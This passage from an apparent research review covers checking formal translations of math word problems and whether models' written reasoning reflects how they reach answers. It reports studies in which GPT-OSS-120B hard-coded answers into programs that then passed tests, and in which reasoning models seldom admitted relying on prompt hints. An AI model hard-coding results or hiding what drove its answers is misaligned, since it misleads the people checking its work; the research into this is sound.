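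Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science*, found that letting models compile and revise their translations helped less on longer texts. When models translated whole subsections of a logic textbook, revision raised the share of translations that compiled but not the share that matched the reference. However, the matching program can reject a correct translation that is written differently from the reference.

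While building the reference translation, Feng and colleagues' agent left out a condition from the end of a long definition. Lean accepted the result, and a person found the mistake only by tracing why later proofs kept failing. A word problem has no later proofs to expose the mistake, so a condition lost from its last sentence could go unnoticed.

*KELPS* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) used an explicit intermediate language, much as the graph route does, and converted it into Lean with fixed rules. On a set of competition problems, 88.9 per cent of its translations compiled, against 81 per cent of DeepSeek-V3's. The scores for meaning were almost equal, at 4.05 and 4.00 out of 5. Translations that did not compile scored 0, so DeepSeek-V3's compiled translations must have averaged higher than those of *KELPS*. However, DeepSeek-V3 also assigned the scores, which may have biased them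 in its favour.

Some systems now give feedback on meaning as well. In *Sage* (2026), a reviewing model scores each draft and points out mismatches with the text. The correcting model is instructed to prefer a faithful draft with a syntax error to a valid draft with the wrong meaning.

### Asking a model to review the parse

A reviewer that reads both the text and the graph could notice that Tom, not Ann, gave away the pens. It could also see an error in a correct graph. Vaccarino and colleagues measured both effects by having language models review and rewrite their own translations. Across five test sets and four models, the rewriting introduced errors into 11.8 per cent of the translations that had been correct.

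Their alternative, DRAGO, uses ordinary programs to diagnose errors. The programs check, for example, whether the translation declares as many objects as the text mentions, or whether its conditions contradict each other. A language model then rewrites the faulty part, and DRAGO keeps the new version only if it runs and the same checks find fewer faults.

DRAGO broke only 1.3 per cent of the correct translations, and average accuracy was 8.7 points higher with DRAGO than with the models' own reviews. On logic problems, the reviewing models flagged 90.6 per cent of the correct translations, while DRAGO's programs flagged 42.6 per cent. DRAGO is weakest on translations that omit something but still run, because its programs then have no failure to diagnose. It would probably also miss the error in the example of Tom's 17 pens.

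False alarms matter more as parsers improve. Suppose a share e of parses are wrong, and a reviewer rejects a share f of the right ones and accepts a share m of the wrong ones. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues give the share of rejections that are real errors as:

e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f)

If f and m are both 10 per cent and 30 per cent of the parses are wrong, 79 per cent of the rejected parses are actually wrong. If only 1 per cent of the parses are wrong, the figure drops to 8 per cent, so a reviewer that helps with a weak parser would mostly raise false alarms with a strong one.

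Their results with newer models fit this. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each translated the 227 statements in one attempt, and GPT-5.2 rejected 54 of the translations that compiled. Two newer models later reviewed those 54 and classed only 4 as translation errors. Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the reviewers, so it was partly checking its own work. However, Lean also proved the two translations equivalent in nine pairs that GPT-5.2 had graded differently, so the two grades in each pair could not both be right.

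### Translating the graph back into words

In back-translation, a model turns the formal version into ordinary language so that a person or another model can compare it with the original. If the formal version swaps the giver and recipient in "Tom gives Ann 5 pens", the back-translation would read "Ann gives Tom 5 pens", and the error would be easy to see.

But the back-translation can introduce its own errors. Opedal and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo write stories from graphs they had edited, and in two of the five examples in their appendix, the story swapped the sender and the recipient. If a graph already had the names swapped, the same mistake would make the story match the original text and hide the error. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues avoided back-translation in KELPS because they found that it lost meaning. MathWorld's lines have fixed slots, so an ordinary program could fill in a template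 such as "Ann receives 5 pens from Tom" without that risk.

Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, compared several checks on Lean statements, some of which they had deliberately altered. With about 3 per cent false alarms, the checks detected these shares of the unfaithful statements:

| Check | Detected |
|---|---|
| Lean's check that the statement is well formed | 11.4% |
| Back-translation | 58.9% |
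| A language model as judge | 63.3% |
| Testing what follows from the statement | 89.6% |

For the last check, a language model reads the original text and lists what should or should not follow from it, and Lean tests the formal statement against the list. The equivalent for Tom's problem would be to require that he has fewer pens afterwards than before, and an answer of 17 fails this test. The ranking is more reliable than the exact figures, because the abstract gives a different number for the first check and the counts in the dataset table do not add up to the stated total.

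### Comparing several parses

If a parser makes a mistake only occasionally, parsing the same text several times will reveal it, because the parses will differ. In 2023, taking a majority vote over 40 attempts improved Codex's results. Vaccarino and colleagues found much less benefit with recent models. They generated three translations of each logic problem and used a program to choose one, which raised average accuracy from 78.6 to 80.0 per cent. Always choosing the best of the three would have raised it to only 81.3 per cent, while DRAGO reached 88.8 per cent.

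The models mostly repeated their mistakes. On one set of 500 logic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6's three translations led to different results in only 7 cases. A parser that always swaps the names in a transfer would return 17 every time. Parses from different models should disagree more often, although they can also share errors.

Checking the answer against a rough estimate, as in Piehl and colleagues' method, doesn't depend on a second parse. It would catch the error that gave Tom 17 pens, but not a swap that changed a larger total only slightly.

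### Checking a finished solution

The formal step can also come after a language model has written a solution in prose. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (Zhou and Zhang, 2025) does this with a system called MATH-VF. A language model translates each statement of the solution into a formal language close to ordinary mathematics and labels it as a given fact, an assumption, a definition, a theorem or a conclusion. It also records which earlier statements each conclusion depends on. A second model then checks every conclusion against those statements, using SymPy and Z3.

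MATH-VF catches arithmetic slips and conclusions that do not follow. It is less reliable at catching misreadings, because it accepts given facts without proof. If a solution misreads the problem and states that Ann gave Tom 5 pens, 12 + 5 = 17 still follows. The translating model also has the original problem and might detect the conflict, but SymPy and Z3 would not.

On 500 competition problems, MATH-VF correctly judged 95.7 per cent of DeepSeek-V3's solutions. The same checking model without tools correctly judged 89.5 per cent, about what it would have scored by approving every solution, since DeepSeek-V3 had solved 89.5 per cent of the problems. When DeepSeek-V3 received MATH-VF's feedback, the share solved rose to 92.4 per cent, compared with 90.1 per cent when it was asked to criticise its own work.

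MATH-VF did less well on school problems. On solutions to GSM8K problems, it had an F-score of 77.2 for finding errors, compared with 87.3 for a 72-billion-parameter model trained to check steps. MATH-VF did slightly better than the trained model on one of the two harder sets and slightly worse on the other.

Zhou and Zhang's worked example also contains a mistake. The step it checks is that x² < y whenever this expression is negative:

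3ˣx² − 3ˣy − 3ˣ + x² − y − 1

The example gives the factors as (3ˣ + 1)(x² − y + 1) and marks the step as correct. The second factor should be x² − y − 1. At x = 0 and y = 0 the expression is −2, but 0 < 0 is false, so the step is wrong. SymPy would not make this mistake. In MATH-VF, however, language models pass the expressions to the tools and report the results, so they can introduce errors before or after a correct calculation.

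*Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026) describes a related problem in checking reasoning about computer programs. If the model mistranslates a correct step, the checker reports a nonexistent error, and if it mistranslates a wrong step, the checker may approve it. The model sometimes left out a limit that an earlier step had placed on a variable. The equivalent in a word problem would be checking how many pens Tom has left while ignoring the sentence in which he gave some away.

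## Inspecting how an answer was reached

People read a graph or a written solution to find mistakes and to learn where the answer came from. Opedal and colleagues present MathWorld as a basis for "interpretable" solvers. Researchers use "interpretable" for at least three properties, and a method can have one without the others.

| Property | Question about Will's 9 toys | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
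| Dependence | Did the 9 come from what the reader sees? | Change a number in it and see whether the answer changes |
| Checkability | Can a person compare it with the story and notice a mistake? | Plant a mistake and see whether people find it |
| Explanation | Why did the model write this and not something else? | Change the model's input or internal state and see what it writes |

A neural network's answer depends on its weights, but nobody could check a printout of those weights against the problem's story.

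In MathWorld, the answer necessarily depends on the graph, because the solver computes it only from the graph. If someone changes the 83 in Will's first container to 91, the solver returns 11 toys.

Checking the graph takes some effort. By a rough count, Will's graph has 17 things to compare with the text: 11 properties of containers, 3 properties of relations, 2 arrow directions and the reference variable. A reader also has to know which way a rate arrow should point. Even trained annotators often disagreed about the details when drawing graphs, although checking a graph should be easier than drawing one.

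The graph does not show why the parser made its choices. The parser could have produced the same graph by interpreting "spent" correctly, by recalling a similar problem from its training data, or by working out the 9 first and then choosing relations to match.

### Whether the answer depends on the written steps

In an early test of intermediate quantities in 2023, Opedal and colleagues picked a container or relation at random from each problem's hand-made graph and used a template to turn it into a question. For the problem about Will, one such question could be how many dollars he has left. They gave GPT-3 the generated question and the original one in separate prompts, without worked examples.

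| | Intermediate question right | Intermediate question wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Final question right | 46.0% | 25.7% |
| Final question wrong | 11.0% | 17.3% |

When GPT-3 got the final question right, it answered only 64 per cent of the intermediate questions correctly. Opedal and colleagues took this as a sign that it was using shortcuts instead of building a model of the situation, but added that the template questions might explain some of the result. GPT-3 is several generations old, so the figure is mainly of historical interest.

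More recent tests alter the written steps themselves. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took chains of thought that had led to correct answers, changed one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue from there. On GSM8K, they changed a number or swapped an operation. If the altered step gave Will 83 − 47 = 44 dollars, a continuation that used it would end with 11 toys.

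These results are for Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and BIG-Bench Hard is a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

| | Accuracy before any change | Ignored the change | Pointed out the mistake | Gave a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

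On school word problems, a wrong step almost never led to a wrong answer. A teacher checking a solution that ended with 9 toys might find the error 83 − 47 = 44, but the answer didn't use that step.

Jia and Mu conclude that the written steps matter more on harder tasks. When they altered numbers in multistep arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard, 64.5 per cent of the continuations gave a wrong answer. But when they inserted misleading sentences into the benchmark's computational tasks, the answer was wrong only 19 to 24 per cent of the time, so the kind of change seems to matter too. All three models they tested had fewer than 10 billion parameters.

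In the GSM8K experiment, the model still had the story and its own earlier steps in its input, so it could write a correct version of the damaged step before it answered. The result therefore does not show that the whole chain of thought is unnecessary.

Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2025), in *KisMATH*, tested the chain as a whole. They began by extracting a graph from each finished chain of thought:

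1. A program finds every mathematical expression in the question, the chain and the answer.
2. It starts at the answer and searches backwards for expressions that share a number or term with it.
3. It repeats the search from each match until it reaches expressions in the question.
4. It removes anything with no path to the question and turns the arrows round, so that they run from question to answer.

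For Will's problem, the program traces the answer, 9, back to 36 / 4 = 9. It links the 4 to the question and the 36 to 83 − 47 = 36, and the 83 and 47 are also in the question. The resulting computation graph doesn't record that the 36 is in dollars. Because the program matches numbers without checking what they measure, it could also connect 4 dollars to an unrelated 4 days. In about 10 per cent of cases it found no path from question to answer, and Saha and colleagues repaired the expressions by hand.

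OpenAI's o3 wrote the chains for 1,671 problems, 983 of them from GSM8K, and Saha and colleagues kept only those with right answers. They gave the chains to 15 open models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters, and blocked each model's access to parts of the chain just before it answered. On GSM8K, hiding the expressions in the graph changed the first token of the answer in 70.9 per cent of cases, while hiding all the other text changed it in 10.3 per cent. On competition problems, most models showed no significant difference between the two, probably because more of the reasoning there is in words.

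The models therefore used the written mathematics, but the graph includes the line that states the result. A model that only copied the 9 from "36 / 4 = 9" would also fail if that line were hidden, so the test does not show that the subtraction mattered. The models were also reading o3's reasoning instead of their own.

The two studies are compatible because a model may need the written mathematics to answer, yet still be able to correct one wrong line if it can keep writing.

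### What the steps reveal about the model

Dependence alone does not tell a reader which steps mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured a step's importance by how much it changed the chance of reaching the same final answer:

importance = chance after the step − chance before the step

The researchers estimated the chance of the final answer at a given point by having the model finish its reasoning 50 times from there. In one response to a geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error. The first remark changed nothing, but the second raised the chance of the final answer from about 52 to 94 per cent because it led the model to use the wrong sign in a coordinate.

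In one small Qwen model's responses, only about 2 per cent of steps changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points. Responses to GSM8K problems were less likely to contain any such step than responses to hard competition problems. In Will's case, "83 − 47 = 36" could have an importance of zero, because a good model would almost certainly reach 9 from any point, but the line would still be a necessary part of the argument. Du and colleagues make the same point about logical expressions. Low importance is therefore no reason to skip a step when checking a solution.

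Du and colleagues then had language models try to identify the important steps from the text. Even after training for the task, the models did poorly on responses that ended in a right answer. Of the 0.5 per cent of steps they rated most important, only 8 to 16 per cent were actually important. On responses that ended in a wrong answer, 55 to 60 per cent were, perhaps because an obvious mistake is easier to spot than a helpful idea.

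People also find it hard to infer how a model uses its own text. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, showed 80 adults with university degrees the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B wrote for GSM8K problems. Participants had to choose which of four earlier sentences, if removed, would change a marked sentence. They were right 29 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent expected from guessing, and nobody scored above 48 per cent.

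In one question about sprints, the right choice was a remark about breaking the problem down step by step. Without that remark, the model wrote a sentence about what to find first instead of "Each sprint is 60 meters." A person could fail to predict this change and still notice a wrong multiplication, so the task has little to do with checking arithmetic. The result is evidence that readers can't see why the model wrote what it did, but it doesn't show whether they can check the steps for errors.

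Models can also leave out of their explanations something that influenced their answers. Jia and Mu cite work by Yanda Chen and others (2025) in which reasoning models acknowledged relying on a hint in the prompt less than 20 per cent of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) summarises a comparison in which reasoning models were substantially more faithful than other models, but the comparison covered only one type of hint and only MMLU questions. These results are not evidence about ordinary word problems, which seldom come with a suggested answer.

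*Position* (2026) describes a method that tests a model's stated reasoning by changing whatever it presented as decisive, then comparing the new answer with the one the reasoning implies. If Will's game cost 43 dollars instead of 47, the reasoning implies 40 / 4 = 10 toys. An answer of 9 would show that the reasoning was a poor guide to how the model reached its answer. An answer of 10 would be weaker evidence, because a model that solved the problem in some other way would also give it.

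Jia and Mu could also predict fairly well from Gemma's internal activity whether it would ignore, correct or follow an altered step. When they pushed that activity in the corresponding direction, the behaviour mostly stayed the same, so the signal was useful for prediction but probably didn't cause the behaviour.

### When the model finds the answer before writing the program

A program does not always avoid these difficulties, even though anyone can run it and see what answer it gives. A parser that is a reasoning model writes a chain of thought before the program, and it may solve the problem there. The earlier study of scheduling and logic puzzles reported this, and *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) examined it in detail.

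They call reasoning solver-like if it assigns, tests or rules out values for the unknowns. In a scheduling problem, for example, listing the hours when each person is busy is part of describing the problem, while concluding that everyone is free only from 9:00 to 9:30 is solver-like.

The study covers 2,000 outputs from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.8-27B. It used 100 problems from each of four sets: calendar scheduling, meeting planning, zebra puzzles and BlocksWorld (rearranging stacks of blocks). The models wrote either Python or declarative code, which was PDDL (a planning language) for BlocksWorld and Z3 for the other sets. None of the sets contains arithmetic word problems. A language model labelled each paragraph of reasoning, and it agreed with a human annotator on 103 of 110 paragraphs.

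Amonkar and colleagues needed the models' complete reasoning, and they note that Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini return at most a summary of it. Anyone using those models through their ordinary interfaces therefore can't inspect the full chain of thought, and a summary may omit the passage where the model found the answer.

Solver-like behaviour appeared in 85 per cent of the chains of thought and took up 24 per cent of the reasoning tokens. In 77 per cent of all chains, the solver-like paragraphs contained a complete answer before the model wrote the program.

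Most programs then computed the answer again, but 163 of the 1,791 that ran (9 per cent) took some or all of it from the reasoning.

| What the program did | Programs | Right when the answer in the reasoning was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Printed an answer without computing it | 47 | 0 of 19 |
| Computed the answer, but with some decisions copied from the reasoning | 88 | 1 of 13 |
| Searched in an order or with a preference chosen to reproduce that answer | 28 | 2 of 2 |
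| Searched independently | 1,628 | 32% of 84 |

GPT-OSS-120B wrote all 47 hard-coded programs, 40 for meeting planning and 7 for BlocksWorld, and all were in Python. Hard-coding is difficult to detect from results because programs of every kind usually passed the test when the reasoning contained the right answer. All 26 such hard-coded programs passed, as did at least 93 per cent of each other kind.

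These results weaken the claim that a program shows how the model found the answer. An independent program shows one way to compute its output, and the output depends on the program. But the model had often already reached an answer in another way, which the program doesn't record. A hard-coded program shows no computation at all. If the model guessed that Will could buy 9 toys, a program consisting of print(9) would only output that guess, leaving nothing for the solver to compute.

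Agreement between the reasoning and the program is also weaker evidence of a correct answer than it seems. Where the reasoning gave a wrong answer, 37 of the 84 independent programs printed the same one. The most likely cause is a shared misreading. If a model misreads Will's 47 dollars as a gain, its reasoning and its program will both give 32.5 toys.

MathWorld's notation should make hard-coding easier to catch. A parser that had already solved Will's problem could write a container with 9 toys into the graph. Comparing the graph's numbers with the text would reveal this, because the text contains no 9.

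Solver-like behaviour mostly wasted tokens. Amonkar and colleagues compared outputs for the same problem and found no link between the amount of this behaviour and accuracy. It was more common with Python than with the declarative languages. In meeting planning, it made up 38 per cent of the reasoning before Python programs and 18 per cent before Z3 code, presumably because Z3 finds the order of the meetings, whereas a Python programmer has to design that search.

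### Hiding the numbers until the program runs

Amonkar and colleagues tried three ways to stop models from solving the problem in their reasoning. The first, a warning in the prompt illustrated with a word problem about hourly pay, lowered the solver-like share of the reasoning by only about a quarter. GPT-OSS almost stopped hard-coding its meeting plans, but some of its programs still followed an order of meetings it had chosen in its reasoning.

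Putting five problems in one prompt cut solver-like tokens per problem by 62 per cent. It also shortened the rest of the reasoning almost as much, and accuracy fell by 5.9 points.

Placeholders worked far better. Amonkar and colleagues replaced every name, day, time and duration with a label such as T1, and supplied the real values only when the program ran. Solver-like tokens fell by 97 per cent, from 2,820 to 78 per problem. Accuracy rose by 2.6 points, although the uncertainty range includes zero. Qwen's reasoning became 54 per cent longer, partly because it included attempts to allow for the hidden values, while GPT-OSS's became 31 per cent shorter.

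The same method can be applied to a word problem such as "A baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 50 rolls. How many are left?" The parser would receive placeholders instead of the numbers, as in "A baker fills N1 trays with N2 rolls each and sells N3 rolls."

| | Numbers visible | Numbers hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 6 × 12 = 72, and 72 − 50 = 22 | There are N1 × N2 rolls, and N3 of them are sold |
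| Program that computes | left = 6 * 12 - 50 | left = N1 * N2 - N3 |
| Hard-coded program | left = 22 | Not possible, because the parser never sees the values |

An ordinary program then sets N1 to 6, N2 to 12 and N3 to 50, and the interpreter returns 22. The parser could not have produced that number, so it must have come from running the program.

The parser can still misread the sale and write N1 * N2 + N3, which gives 122. But placeholders make it easy to rerun the program with other values. If the baker sells all 72 rolls, the correct program returns 0 and the wrong one returns 144.

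Placeholders would probably achieve less in arithmetic than in scheduling, because a parser that outputs N1 * N2 - N3 has already planned the whole solution. A MathWorld parser would leave more to the solver, since its rate and transfer relations give only the equations x1 / N2 = N1 and x1 − N3 = x2.

Many word problems express quantities in phrases that are hard to hide, such as "twice as many" or "the other brother". The values can also help a parser interpret the text, for example by showing that a price must be in cents. Amonkar and colleagues point out that the method works only where the values can be separated from the structure of the problem. They tested it with two models on the two scheduling sets.

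### People checking graphs and written solutions

Whether a graph makes an answer easier to check depends on what people notice when they read it. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, tested this with 125 undergraduates at two American universities. Each student saw ten solutions to GSM8K problems, all in the same one of four formats. They judged whether each solution was correct and named the faulty step if it wasn't.

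| Format | Judged correctly | Faulty step identified | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Interactive program | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

The graph did best on every measure, but the differences among the three interactive formats were not statistically significant, and neither were the differences in time. Interactive text scored 7 points higher than plain text, and the graph scored 5 points higher still. Much of the improvement may come from the layout, because all three interactive formats had features that the plain text lacked. They showed a summary of the problem beside the solution and used matching colours for each quantity, and most had buttons for moving through the steps.

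Nine of every ten solutions were wrong, so a student who marked them all wrong would have scored 90 per cent, higher than the average for any format. The figures for identifying the faulty step are more informative, because a student can't score well on that task by giving the same verdict every time. Zhou and colleagues also report the same statistical test result for accuracy, faulty steps and time, which suggests a copying error, so the statistics need some caution.

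The graphs in the study connected the numbers and operations of a solution, so they were closer to DAGGER's computation graphs than to MathWorld's containers. The planted mistakes included wrong calculations, which a solver would prevent. They also included wrong operations and numbers that did not match the problem, and a parse can contain both of these errors.

Studies of people checking this kind of output are scarce, and neither Zhou and colleagues nor Levy and colleagues tested schoolchildren or teachers. Undergraduates who have taken mathematics beyond high school can already solve GSM8K problems, so they can compare a solution with their own. A child who is still learning can't do that, and may find a diagram helpful or just one more thing to learn. A closer test of MathWorld would give pupils and teachers the story and its graph, with senders swapped and arrows reversed as planted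 mistakes. Both groups would need training first, as the MathWorld annotators did.
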